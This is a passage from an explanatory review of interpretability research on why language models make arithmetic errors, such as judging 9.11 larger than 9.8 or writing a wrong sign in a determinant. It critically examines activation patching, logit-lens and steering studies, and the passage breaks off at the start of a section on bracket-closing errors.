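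Linear probes could read the correct sum, 13, from Qwen2.5-1.5B's residual stream only in the higher layers, well after the consistency heads had compared the written numbers. Phi-3-Mini had the sum partly available in its middle layers and was also the best at catching matching errors, as the timing account would predict. But the probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught almost none of these errors.

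The team attempted a repair by making the late result available early. They took the layer 22 state at the first digit of the written sum and added it to the layer 1 state at the second digit. At the first digit, the model has read "1" and is predicting the next digit, so its late layers probably contain the correct "3". Adding this state at the position of the written "6" lets the middle layers process the expected digit along with the written one.

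Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and it remained about as good at detecting errors in the sum alone. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini also improved greatly, while Llama-3.2-3B improved only modestly. Unlike Biran and colleagues, the team used one pair of layers per model for all prompts, so the gain can't come from choosing whichever patch happened to work on each question. The scoring also rules out the possibility that a model merely became more likely to report errors. Adding a late state from a different sum would still be useful to confirm that the repair works by supplying the number 13.

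### A fault between components

These arithmetic errors come from the order in which two components run. The consistency heads compare the written numbers correctly, and the later layers compute the sum correctly, but too late for the heads to use it. Someone who inspected either component alone would find nothing wrong. Removing a consistency head wouldn't help, because the middle layers would still lack the sum.

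Such an error can still have a compact cause, since moving one state can correct it. But the cause is that the network lacks a connection from a later layer to an earlier one. Heads above layer 22 could still compare the sum with the written number, but the models apparently haven't learned to do so in the few layers that remain.

Bertolazzi and colleagues asked for the verdict immediately after the solution. If order is the problem, letting the model write its own answer to 5 + 8 first should help without patching, because the consistency heads could then compare its 13 with the 16 in the solution.

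## Saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8

Several language models have answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) traces this error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the attention heads of layer 10 and reports a repair that always works. His claim is far more exact than Li and colleagues' claim about the coin puzzle. He argues that any eight of the layer's even-numbered heads are enough to correct the answer, that seven are too few, and that odd-numbered heads never help.

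The evidence is much weaker than the claim. It comes almost entirely from one question, and the paper contradicts itself on how many heads the repair needs.

Newer models mostly avoid the error. On a comparison page by the vendor Opper, for example, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both choose 9.9 over 9.11.

### One question in three formats

Sandoval asked "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats. The plain format adds "Answer:" after the question. The question-and-answer format puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" on a new line after it. The chat format uses the model's official template. Across 1,000 runs of each, the model was always right in the plain format, always wrong in the question-and-answer format and wrong 95% of the time in the chat format. The model can therefore answer correctly, but whether it does depends on a few characters around the question.

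Sandoval used the logit lens to see where the model's predictions diverge between the formats, and found a clear difference at layer 25 of 32. In the plain format, "9" became the top token at that layer. In the question-and-answer format, the top token was "both" at 36.5%, and "9" had only 0.3%. He interprets the rise of "9" as the model committing to the right answer.

But 9.8 and 9.11 both start with "9", so the result shows only that the model was about to start its answer with a number in one format and with a word in the other. Seeing which number it chooses would require looking at the token after "9.", where the options are "8" and "11".

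Sandoval also tested and rejected his own hypothesis that the tokens that make up the format were crowding out the numbers. Those tokens accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in failing formats and 59.4% in the working one, but varying their share between 40% and 60% didn't change the answer.

### Transplanting attention in layer 10

Sandoval then used activation patching, copying internal values from the plain run into the question-and-answer run. Copying the full state of a late layer made the model write gibberish, but copying only the attention part of layer 10 made it answer 9.8. The same patch in layers 11 to 28 left the error in place, and in layers 6 to 9 the answer was wrong or unclear. Copying layer 10's MLP output didn't correct the answer. Copying attention from the question-and-answer run into the plain run made the model give the wrong answer in the plain format.

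The success in both directions is the paper's best evidence. If it holds up, layer 10's attention carries enough of the difference between the formats to determine this answer.

Sandoval is less clear about what he copied. In some places he describes copying attention patterns (the heads' attention weights), which would test only the matching part of a lookup. In others he describes copying attention outputs, which would test the matching and copying parts together. So even a perfect repair wouldn't show which part of the lookup had failed, if either had.

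The two prompts also don't line up. Sandoval copied values by position number, up to the length of the shorter prompt, but the "Q:" at the start of one prompt shifts every later word, so attention computed at one word ended up at another. The last tokens of the longer prompt, including the one where the model starts its answer, seem to have kept their own attention. A repair could still work through the earlier positions, but it would be hard to call that restoring the correct pattern. The misalignment might also explain the gibberish, which Sandoval attributes to incompatible internal states between the formats.

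The patch may instead repair the answer by making the model choose whichever number comes first. The main prompt always names 9.8 first, so such a patch would succeed in every trial. Asking "Which is bigger: 9.11 or 9.8?" would test this, but Sandoval doesn't report that version.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

The repair worked in 1,000 of 1,000 trials, and Sandoval gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. That interval would suit 1,000 independent cases, but he ran the same prompt each time at temperature 0, where the model always picks the token with the highest logit. He also fixed the random seed and processed one prompt at a time. Under those conditions, every run repeats the same calculation, so the 999 runs after the first add almost nothing. They show that the computer gives consistent results, but not that the repair works on other comparisons.

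Some of the reported rates are hard to explain under these settings. A single prompt should fail either always or never, yet the paper reports a 95% failure rate for the chat format in one place and 100% in another. Sandoval also ran several other models ten times each and lists error rates such as 85% and 95%, but an error rate from ten runs must be a multiple of 10%.

The number of different comparisons is a better measure of the evidence. Sandoval tried five.

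| Numbers in the prompt | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Wrong |

The error appeared in two of the five pairs, and the repair corrected one of them. Sandoval nevertheless writes that the repair succeeds whenever the error occurs, and he reports a success rate of 80% across the tested pairs. He seems to have counted the three pairs that needed no repair as successes.

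One success in two says very little about the success rate on new pairs. The exact 95% interval excludes a rate p if a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. With one success in two, the limits are:

lower limit: 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.025, so p ≈ 1.3%

upper limit: 1 − p² = 0.025, so p ≈ 98.7%

Even this interval treats the two pairs as a random sample, which they weren't.

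The failure on 10.9 and 10.11 may not be a fair test of the repair. The answer in the plain format was unclear, so Sandoval had no clearly correct run to copy from. Without that pair, the repair succeeded in one case out of one, with an interval of 2.5% to 100%.

### Thirty-two heads, eight heads or one

Sandoval writes in the paper's introduction that the repair needs all 32 heads of layer 10 and that no subset works even partially, but soon afterwards writes that eight even-numbered heads are enough. A figure shows each even head succeeding 100% of the time when used alone, while a table gives 0% for a single head. An appendix lists the question-and-answer prompt as the one the model gets right. Some of these inconsistencies may be left over from earlier drafts, but a reader can't tell which version the experiments support.

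Testing the claim about "any" eight heads would also have required a very large experiment. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 even heads. Sandoval writes that he tested every combination of one to 16 even heads and every combination of odd heads, with 50 trials each, which comes to 131,070 combinations and more than 6.5 million runs. But he reports a total of more than 3,000 trials and four to five hours of computing time. Finishing 6.5 million runs in five hours would take about 360 runs per second, which isn't realistic for a model of this size if the runs are done one at a time. Perhaps he tested only some of the combinations, in which case "any eight" is an extrapolation.

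Sandoval's explanation for the sharp threshold doesn't work either. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites a layer's internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from among many thousands. He says a correct comparison needs five particular features and each even head contributes to two or three of them. By his account, eight heads are therefore guaranteed to cover all five, while seven are guaranteed to cover only four.

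Suppose that is true, and that any eight even heads cover every feature. Then at most seven even heads can lack a given feature. A group of seven can fail only if all its heads lack the same feature, so each feature allows at most one failing group. With five features, at most five of the 11,440 groups of seven could fail. Nearly all groups should therefore repair the answer, yet Sandoval reports that none do. A threshold could arise if the heads' contributions had to add up to a certain strength, but he explicitly rejects that explanation.

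The feature labels are uncertain too. In the main text, feature 25523 is in layer 10, is labeled as detecting the question-and-answer format, and is about 1.5 times as strong in the failing format. In an appendix, a feature with the same number and the same amplification is in layer 13 and is labeled as processing numbers. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so the same number refers to different features in different layers, and the match in both number and amplification is probably a mistake. Sandoval acknowledges that he inferred what the features mean from when they are active, without testing their effects.

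The experiment also can't show that eight heads are enough to compare numbers, because the other 24 keep running when the attention of eight is replaced. It therefore doesn't support his suggestion that a model could do numerical tasks with only eight even heads and save 75% of the attention computation.

*Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a notice from Sandoval's university, NYU Tandon, repeats the parity claim and reports that the repair improved accuracy by 60%. But in the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that he had to replace for the repair to work.

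### Why an even number means nothing to a transformer

An attention head's number is a label for where its weights sit in a large matrix. If someone swapped two heads along with all their weights, the sum of the heads' outputs would be the same, so the model would write the same text, but an even-numbered head might now have an odd number.

In Llama-3.1-8B, heads 0 to 3 share one set of keys and values, heads 4 to 7 share the next, and so on. If a head's number matters, one would expect the difference to appear between these groups of four rather than between even and odd heads, because each group contains two of each.

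Coincidence doesn't plausibly explain the pattern. If exactly 16 of the 32 heads could repair the answer, the chance that all 16 would happen to be even-numbered is about 1 in 600 million. So either something unknown in training separates even heads from odd ones, or the code that selected and patched the heads has a bug. A bug seems more likely to me, given the other inconsistencies.

Patching code can make a patch look more effective than it is. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that patching any single layer of StableLM-2 1.6B appeared to restore the right answer fully. The researchers traced this to the way their code handled that model's layers and excluded the result from their conclusions. Sandoval's result is different because only layer 10 worked, but a perfect split between 100% and 0% is also a reason to check the patching code.

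As a check, the researcher could renumber the heads by shuffling them within each group of four, moving their weights with them. After confirming that the model's answers stay the same, the researcher would repeat the repair. If the original heads still worked under their new numbers, their ability would be real, even if the parity pattern remained unexplained. If the repair instead worked with whichever heads now had even numbers, the fault would be in the code.

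No one seems to have published an independent replication of the parity rule. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* shows roughly what one would involve, since it repeated an earlier study's experiments on specialized attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, then extended them to Llama 3.1 8B. Sandoval links to his code, which should make a replication easier, but his links to the precomputed data and the demo still contain a placeholder instead of a user name.

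### Tokens, digits and dates

The most common explanation of the error involves how models split numbers into tokens, not particular attention heads. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, models often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". They then compare the last tokens, and 11 is more than 9.

In all five of Sandoval's pairs, comparing the last tokens gives the wrong answer. For example, 25 is more than 4, but 3.25 is less than 3.4. But the model got three of the five right in the question-and-answer format. It also got 9.8 and 9.11 right in the plain format, where the number tokens are the same. Tokenization may make the error possible, but it doesn't explain when the error occurs.

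Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that models' arithmetic errors are often close to the right answer in their digits but far from it in value. For a sum that comes to 833, a model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. When Llama 3 8B compared whole numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time for the units digit, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If the model compared values directly, pairs that differ in the hundreds should be the easiest.

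Levy and Geva then trained probes that place each digit t on a circle, at the angle 2πt/10. These probes recovered all the digits of a number from the model's internal state about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for other bases were much less accurate, and a probe for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time.

They also tested whether Llama uses this representation. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they flipped the part of the state that encodes one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Flipping the tens digit, for example, should change 375 to 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. An earlier linear method produced a specific target number less than 1% of the time. So the digit representation affects what the model writes, though it may not be the only one that does.

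Sandoval cites this work as a reason a model would get 9.11 and 9.8 wrong. But Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers, and storing digits separately doesn't by itself cause the error. A model that compared the first decimal digits, 1 and 8, would answer correctly. To make the error, the model must also misalign the digits by treating the "11" in 9.11 as eleven.

Sandoval suggests that the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because two-digit numbers are tokenized differently. Levy and Geva's description of the tokenizer also weakens this explanation. Llama's tokenizer has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "10" is one token, just like "9".

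*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) provides further evidence that models treat numbers partly as strings of characters. Models had to choose the test tube with the concentration closest to a target. For a target of 785 parts per million, 791 is much closer than 685, but 685 shares more digits with the target. All the models sometimes chose the number with more shared digits over the closer one, and the Llama-3.1 models were among the most prone to this error. These models are from the same family, but the task tested which numbers are similar, not which is bigger.

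A third explanation is that the model confuses decimals with other things written the same way. In 2024, the research organization Transluce used the error to demonstrate Monitor, a tool for inspecting the neurons in a model's MLP layers. According to Sandoval's summary, the main suspected causes were neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses, and turning them down reduced the error rate by 21%. In both contexts, 11 comes after 8. 16x Eval, a vendor of testing software, makes a similar point about version numbers on its blog and suggests adding "In maths" to the question.

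The association with September 11 could explain why 9.11 causes errors while 8.12 doesn't, which tokenization can't. It explains 10.11 less well, and almost any explanation can be made to fit so few pairs.

Sandoval looked for similar neurons and found eight that were more active in the chat format. He then tried to correct the answer by steering, which shifted each neuron from its value in the chat format towards its value in the plain one. This failed, and he concludes that the neurons behind the error are also needed for correct comparisons. But most of these neurons were almost equally active in both formats, so steering barely changed them. A neuron can favour 9.11 equally in both formats and still contribute to the error, if only the plain format has enough support for 9.8 to outweigh it. Turning such neurons down directly, as Transluce did, is a different test.

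### Several repairs for one answer

The different repairs may be compatible. Suppose that, after the model has written "9.", the margin of "8" over "11" is −1 in the question-and-answer format, with date-related neurons contributing −2, layer 10's attention +0.5 and everything else +0.5. Removing the date neurons would raise the margin to +1. Replacing layer 10's attention with a version that contributes +2 would raise it to +0.5. Either change would correct the answer, even if the error began somewhere else.

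Each repair therefore supports a limited conclusion. The plain format shows that the model can answer correctly without any change to its weights. Transluce's result suggests that certain neurons make 9.11 a more likely answer on some prompts. Sandoval's transplant suggests that layer 10's attention can switch the answer for one pair of numbers. To show that this attention is the usual cause of the error, he would need to test many new pairs in both orders, with the heads and the scoring fixed in advance.

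A simpler experiment on the prompts could narrow down the cause before anyone patches a head. The question-and-answer format adds "Q:" before the numbers and replaces "Answer:" with "A:" after them, and Sandoval changed both at once. Testing "Q:" with "Answer:", and "A:" without "Q:", would separate their effects.

Tokens can't attend to later ones, so an ending can't affect how the model processes the numbers before it. If the ending alone determines whether the answer is right, the model's internal states at the two numbers are identical in the right and wrong runs. The difference must then arise after the question, when the model compares the numbers or words its reply.

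The model might even have compared the numbers correctly and still written the wrong one. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found something similar with numbers in different notations. Linear probes identified the larger number fairly accurately from the models' internal states, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. Most of the models answered more accurately after being trained to represent the comparison more clearly. A linear probe trained on other decimals and applied to 9.8 and 9.11 in both formats would show whether Llama's error lies in the comparison or in the reply.

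## Writing one wrong sign in a determinant or an integral

Sandoval's account of the 9.11 error rests on five pairs of numbers. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) used far more data to study an equally small error, a single wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation that is otherwise correct. They collected 3,253 solutions from five models and recorded their own predictions before the main test. They could find where each network writes the sign, but they could not tell from the location alone whether they could change the sign there.

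### One wrong character

The determinant of a square matrix, a grid of numbers with as many rows as columns, is a single number. One way to compute it starts by multiplying each entry in the top row by the determinant of the smaller matrix that remains after deleting that entry's row and column. The next step is to add the products with alternating signs, starting with a plus.

The same three researchers had earlier built a benchmark of such problems. Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq (2026), in *LinAlg-Bench*, give an example with the rows (2, −1, 3), (0, 4, −2) and (−1, 1, 5). The three products are 2 × 22 = 44, −1 × −2 = 2 and 3 × 4 = 12, so:

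determinant = 44 − 2 + 12 = 54

A model that writes a minus before the third product gets 44 − 2 − 12 = 30. Every multiplication is right, and 30 is the correct value of the expression the model wrote.

Qwen2.5-72B made this mistake on a 4×4 matrix. It subtracted the third product, −4 × 30, when it should have added it, so it answered 323 instead of 83.

The other task is integration by parts, which replaces one integral with an easier one:

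∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du

Integrating x²eˣ by parts twice puts one subtraction inside another. The result, x²eˣ − 2(xeˣ − eˣ), expands to x²eˣ − 2xeˣ + 2eˣ, but a model may write −2eˣ at the end.

A failed lookup could plausibly cause either error. A model could get the third sign of a determinant by attending to the second sign and reversing it. If an attention head fetched the first sign instead, the model would write a minus where a plus belongs.

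### How common sign errors are

For LinAlg-Bench, Agarwal and colleagues tested ten models on 660 problems, without access to code or other tools. Language model judges traced each wrong answer to its first wrong step and agreed with human labels in 92.6% of the cases the researchers checked.

| Matrix size | Wrong answers | First mistake was a sign error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 100 | 33 | 33% |
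| 4×4 | 394 | 123 | 31% |
| 5×5 | 662 | 114 | 17% |

The share falls for the largest matrices because models often stop calculating. Invented or abandoned calculations rose from 17% of wrong answers at 3×3 to 47% at 5×5.

Sign errors were rare in the strongest models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B made 221 of the 270 sign errors, and the other five models, including GPT-5.2 and o1, made the remaining 49. Researchers can't inspect the internals of most of these models, so the later study had to use open ones.

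### Predictions on record before the test

Agarwal and colleagues chose Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They generated new 4×4 determinants for each model, from 675 for Qwen to 4,050 for Gemma, which makes fewer mistakes. They also wrote 1,294 integrals. They kept 1,528 model solutions in which the first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign, and 1,725 correct solutions for comparison.

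For each solution, they replayed the model's own text up to the token before the sign, then measured the logit margin between the sign the model wrote and the opposite one.

The team used 1,000 of the cases, the discovery set, to choose which layers to study, and held out the other 2,253. Before scoring a model's held-out cases, they wrote down six predictions for that model, each with a numerical pass mark, and saved them in a repository that records the date of every change. This practice, called preregistration, prevents researchers from running many tests and then presenting the successful ones as what they had expected.

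Of 29 scored predictions, 23 passed, five narrowly missed and one clearly failed. (A thirtieth had no pass mark.) The team drew on the discovery data to set the pass marks, which differed between models, so a pass shows that a pattern recurs on new problems, not that the team foresaw it from theory. Some passes were close. For example, one prediction required 60% of Qwen's determinant errors to peak late in the network, and 61.2% did. The team added one of the 23, on steering Llama, after fixing the predictions, and labels it exploratory.

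Gemma passed only one of its five scored predictions. The paper also gives two accounts of how the team chose Gemma's layers. According to the main text, the discovery data pointed to layers 58 and 60, but according to an appendix, the team had fixed layers 55 and 58 in advance, and the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. If the appendix is right, Gemma's results for layers 58 and 60 are not a fully independent test.

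Preregistration still has a clear benefit here. The only prediction that failed outright was about Qwen, and it did hold one layer above the pair the team had named. Without the preregistration, they could have reported that layer as the one they had meant.

### The last quarter of the network

To find where the model determines the sign, the team applied the logit lens at each layer and noted where the margin for the written sign was largest. They counted an error as confirmed only if that margin was at least 2 logits at the last layer. The table shows the share of confirmed errors for which the margin peaked in the last quarter of the network.

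| Model | Determinants: confirmed errors | Peaked late | Integrals: confirmed errors | Peaked late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 116 of 218 | 72% | 101 of 143 | 70% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 102 of 237 | 95% | 60 of 109 | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 198 of 211 | 97% | 94 of 117 | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 150 of 208 | 94% | 32 of 43 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 137 of 206 | 80% | 33 of 36 | 100% |

The confirmation rule keeps only errors in which the written sign leads by at least 2 logits at the last layer. This excludes a third of all errors and favours late peaks. Among all of Mistral's held-out determinant errors, only 52% peaked late. In the excluded errors, the written sign had a smaller lead or the opposite sign was ahead, so the study leaves open where the model settles on a sign in those cases.

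Correct signs also peaked late, except in Gemma's determinants, where only 36% did. The team then asked the models to do 48 simple subtractions and state the sign of each result. In every model but Gemma, all 48 signs peaked in the last quarter, and all were correct. A late peak is therefore normal when a model writes a sign and is not evidence of an error.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that if the error had arisen earlier and been carried forward, the logit lens would show it in the middle layers. That seems too strong to me. The lens detects information only when it is in the form the model outputs. In Prakash and colleagues' drink stories, the final position held a reference to the second drink for many layers before it held the word "coffee", and checking for "coffee" with the lens would probably have missed the reference. The middle layers could likewise encode that this is the third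 term without yet favouring either sign. A probe trained on those layers to read the term's number would show whether the model already had the wrong number before the late layers wrote the sign.

Some errors that seemed to arise early were artifacts. In Qwen, the closing brackets preceding the sign favour a minus before any layer has run. That preference then disappears, and the sign the model writes becomes consistently favoured only in about the last 5% of the network.

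Only 26 of the 703 confirmed determinant errors were settled early, 16 of them in Gemma. That model seems to copy minus signs from its own recent text in layers 5 to 13. Its preference for a minus sign was stronger when more minus signs were nearby, though the team tested this on just 37 cases. Copying from earlier text requires attention, so these 16 errors are the study's best candidates for a bad lookup, but the team did not trace the attention heads involved.

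### Late MLP layers and late heads

Since the margin is roughly a sum, the team could calculate how much each component added to it directly. They compared each component's output with the direction that separates "minus" from "plus" in the output matrix. In four of the models, a few of the last MLP layers contributed most, such as layers 77 and 79 of 80 in Llama and layers 37 to 39 of 40 in Mistral. In Phi-4, the contributions were spread across about fifteen layers. The same layers wrote the sign whether it was right or wrong.

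Removing that direction from one MLP layer at a time had little effect outside Llama, apparently because other layers write the same sign. Removing it from five late layers together lowered the margin for the wrong sign on held-out determinants by 4.25 logits in Llama and 2.52 in Qwen. For random sets of five layers, the drops were 0.67 and 0.42. In Mistral, removing it from the chosen layers lowered the margin by only 0.32, and in Phi-4 the random sets had a larger effect than the chosen ones. The causal evidence for these layers is good in Llama and Qwen but weaker in the others.

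The team also removed attention heads one at a time, only at the position where the model is about to write the sign. This is a cleaner test than removing heads throughout the text, as Li and colleagues did. According to the main text, removing a head lowered the margin by at most 0.46 logits. But according to an appendix, removing one Gemma head lowered it by 1.01 on the discovery integrals and by 0.45 on held-out ones. In the main results, no single removal changed a sign. In Qwen, even removing all the attention in layer 77 corrected none of the errors.

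Gemma's results on integrals are a partial exception. Removing all the heads that seemed to favour the wrong sign lowered the held-out margin by 0.80, nearly as much as removing the sign direction from the chosen MLP layers, which lowered it by 0.91.

So in most cases the error isn't a failed lookup by a late attention head. But the team removed only 5 to 12 candidate heads per model, all from late layers. An MLP layer can get information about earlier terms only through attention, so a head in layer 30 could still have fetched the wrong term number, and layer 79 could then have written the sign that fits it.

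### Layers that favour minus

Some late MLP layers, which the team calls stamps, push towards a minus sign regardless of which sign the model goes on to write. Others, called amplifiers, push towards the sign the model goes on to write.

Solutions in which the model wrote a plus distinguish the two. For determinants, the table shows the average number of logits that one late layer in each model added to the margin for the written sign. A negative number in the first two columns means the layer pushed towards a minus even though the model wrote a plus.

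| Model and layer | Wrong plus | Right plus | Wrong minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 58 | −0.98 | +2.30 | +2.18 |
| Mistral, layer 39 | −0.14 | +0.99 | +0.18 |
| Phi-4, layer 39 | +1.56 | +2.12 | +0.97 |
| Llama, layer 79 | +2.99 | +3.38 | +1.13 |
| Qwen, layer 75 | −0.72 | −1.02 | +1.74 |

When Qwen writes a wrong plus, the right sign is a minus, so layer 75's push towards a minus could be a correction. The correct solutions rule this out, because layer 75 pushes towards a minus even when the plus is right, which fits a stamp. Layer 77 pushes back towards a plus, and the team suggests that Qwen errs when this push is too weak.

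Gemma's layer 58 doesn't fit either label. It pushes towards a minus when the plus is wrong and towards a plus when the plus is right, so it may partly respond to which sign is correct. But when the model writes a wrong minus, the layer pushes towards that minus.

None of the layers the team selected is a fixed stamp for plus. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because people write negative results with a minus but usually write positive ones without a sign. In a small test, Qwen already had a minus stamp in layer 78 before instruction training, but it was weaker than in the final model. That fits the explanation, but the team did not count signs in any training text.

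A preference for minus can't explain every sign error. The models wrote a wrong minus 1,037 times and a wrong plus 491 times. Qwen, which has the clearest stamp, wrote a wrong minus 102 times and a wrong plus 104 times on determinants.

### Subtracting the minus

The team then tried to change the signs by steering. Their direction, d, is the output matrix's vector for "minus" less its vector for "plus", rescaled to length 1. In two late layers per model, they changed the MLP output h to:

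h − α(h · d)d

If the output contains 2 units of the minus direction, α = 1 leaves 0 and α = 3 leaves −4. The strongest setting therefore replaces a layer's preference for minus with a preference for plus that is twice as strong.

At α = 3, the edit flipped between 4% and 93% of the wrong minuses in the held-out data, depending on the model and task. The 93% is 13 of 14 integrals in Llama. The next table combines the discovery and held-out cases and also shows the effect on the other kinds of solution. Each cell gives the share of signs that flipped, with the number of cases in brackets.

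| Model | Task | Wrong minus | Wrong plus | Right minus | Right plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Determinants | 39% (84) | 2% (131) | 59% (126) | 10% (62) |
| Gemma | Integrals | 54% (61) | 0% (79) | 37% (175) | 0% (25) |
| Mistral | Determinants | 34% (185) | 55% (38) | 63% (147) | 79% (53) |
| Mistral | Integrals | 76% (91) | 18% (11) | 75% (114) | 93% (85) |
| Phi-4 | Determinants | 3% (173) | 3% (30) | 1% (176) | 4% (23) |
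| Phi-4 | Integrals | 4% (108) | 0% (8) | 0% (130) | 0% (66) |
| Llama | Determinants | 35% (121) | 43% (68) | 95% (138) | 0% (72) |
| Llama | Integrals | 81% (26) | 0% (13) | 100% (24) | 0% (46) |
| Qwen | Determinants | 28% (39) | 0% (104) | 42% (159) | 0% (29) |
| Qwen | Integrals | 37% (35) | no cases | 0% (50) | no cases |

As a control, the team made changes of the same size in a random direction. These flipped only one of the 923 wrong minuses, so a general disturbance doesn't explain the effect. But a random direction barely affects the difference between two particular tokens. Since d is that difference by definition, subtracting enough of it just before the output is bound to lower the score of "minus" relative to "plus". The experiment is therefore better evidence of how large a change each model can withstand than of the model making its decision along d.

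### Moving "minus" without moving "wrong"

In Llama's determinants, the edit flipped 35% of the wrong minuses, but the column for right minuses shows that it also flipped 95% of those. If the team had tested only errors, the edit would have looked like a partial fix for sign errors.

The direction contains no information about which sign is correct, so the edit makes a minus less likely even where a minus belongs. Llama solved 2,306 of its 2,850 determinants and made 234 sign errors. Nearly every correct expansion contains minuses, so applying the edit to every sign would ruin far more answers than it fixed.

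When there are only two plausible answers, a method that pushes the model towards one of them will correct every error where the model gave the other. The same concern applies to Sandoval's repair, which might make the model choose whichever number comes first. An easy way to check is to run the repair on answers that were already right. Agarwal and colleagues state this check as a rule for all their interventions, although they did not remove single heads from correct solutions.

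In Qwen's integrals, the edit flipped 13 of 35 wrong minuses and none of the 50 right ones. A direction built from two token vectors contains no information about whether a sign is correct, so perhaps the right signs had larger margins.

The team also tried to repair errors by taking a late layer's average output from correct solutions and putting it into runs with errors. In Llama's layer 79, this flipped 27 of 189 wrong signs. Averaging only correct solutions with the same written sign as the error flipped 8, and the wrong sign's average margin rose. Most of the apparent repair therefore came from the mix of signs in the correct solutions, and very little from their being correct.

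### Why Phi-4 keeps its signs

Phi-4 had among the highest shares of late errors on both tasks, yet steering flipped only 3% to 4% of its wrong minuses. This is the main evidence for the claim in the paper's title. The other models add little, because all ten combinations of model and task had a high share of late errors. With no low shares to compare against, the results can't show whether location predicts how well steering works.

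The edit did lower Phi-4's margin for a wrong minus on determinants, by 8.8 logits on average, more than in any other model. Mistral's margin fell by only 0.68 on average, yet 34% of its signs flipped. The results differ because Phi-4 started with much larger margins. In the discovery data, its median margin for a wrong sign was 17.8 logits on determinants and about 30 on integrals, while Mistral's medians were between 0.5 and 3.

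The edit removed roughly half of Phi-4's margin of 17.8, so the model still clearly favored the minus sign. At α = 12, steering one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and steering another flipped 29 of 40 integral errors. So the direction does influence Phi-4, but overcoming this margin takes a much stronger intervention.

Phi-4 also spreads the writing over more layers. The two steered layers supplied only about a fifth to a quarter of the MLP layers' support for the wrong sign. Removing the fifteen most important MLP layers together reduced the margin on determinants by just 1.34 logits.

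In their discussion, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that steering changes stamps more easily than amplifiers, but their results don't support this. Llama is the clearest amplifier, yet steering flipped more of its wrong minuses than Qwen's on both tasks. The size of the starting margin fits the results better.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar gap between locating facts in a network and changing them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they tested whether causal tracing, a common way of locating facts, shows where to edit them.

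Causal tracing starts by damaging the prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, normally gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle" reduces that to 0.1%. The researchers then restore the original internal state at one place and measure how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = P(Seattle) with noise and the restored state − P(Seattle) with noise alone

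A large effect suggests that the restored state carries the fact. Developers of editing methods had used such results to choose which layer's weights to change, for example to make the model say that the Space Needle is in another city.

Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect with how well edits worked for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. They report similar results with other models, datasets and editing methods.

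Part of the reason may be that the edits' average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But this high success also supports the main point, because an edit could install a new fact in layers where tracing found little sign of the old one.

Tracing and editing also have different goals, since tracing tests which states help restore the true answer, while editing makes the model give a false one. When Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to match tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the true answer anyway, tracing results predicted editing success to some extent. Even then, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

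Agarwal and colleagues present their study as extending this result from editing weights to steering. In GPT-J, edits worked even where tracing had not located the fact, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the repaired component caused the error. In Phi-4, the edit failed at layers that do help to write the sign, so a failed repair rules out a component only if the push was large enough to overcome the margin.

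## Brackets, counting and word problems: errors with no single faulty lookup

In Phi-4, about fifteen layers together produce a single plus or minus sign. An error can be just as spread out. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) explains a common bracket error in computer code as the sum of many contributions, in which unreliable attention heads and neurons outweigh reliable ones. Two later studies also do not trace errors to one attention lookup. One attributes counting errors to an MLP layer, and the other searched for the heads that matter in word problems but recovered only a small part of the margin.

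### Closing the right number of brackets

A line of code such as "print(str(str(160" needs three closing brackets. The models that Rai and colleagues tested have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so they have to choose among them. For each number of brackets, the team wrote 650 prompts that differ only in a three-digit number.

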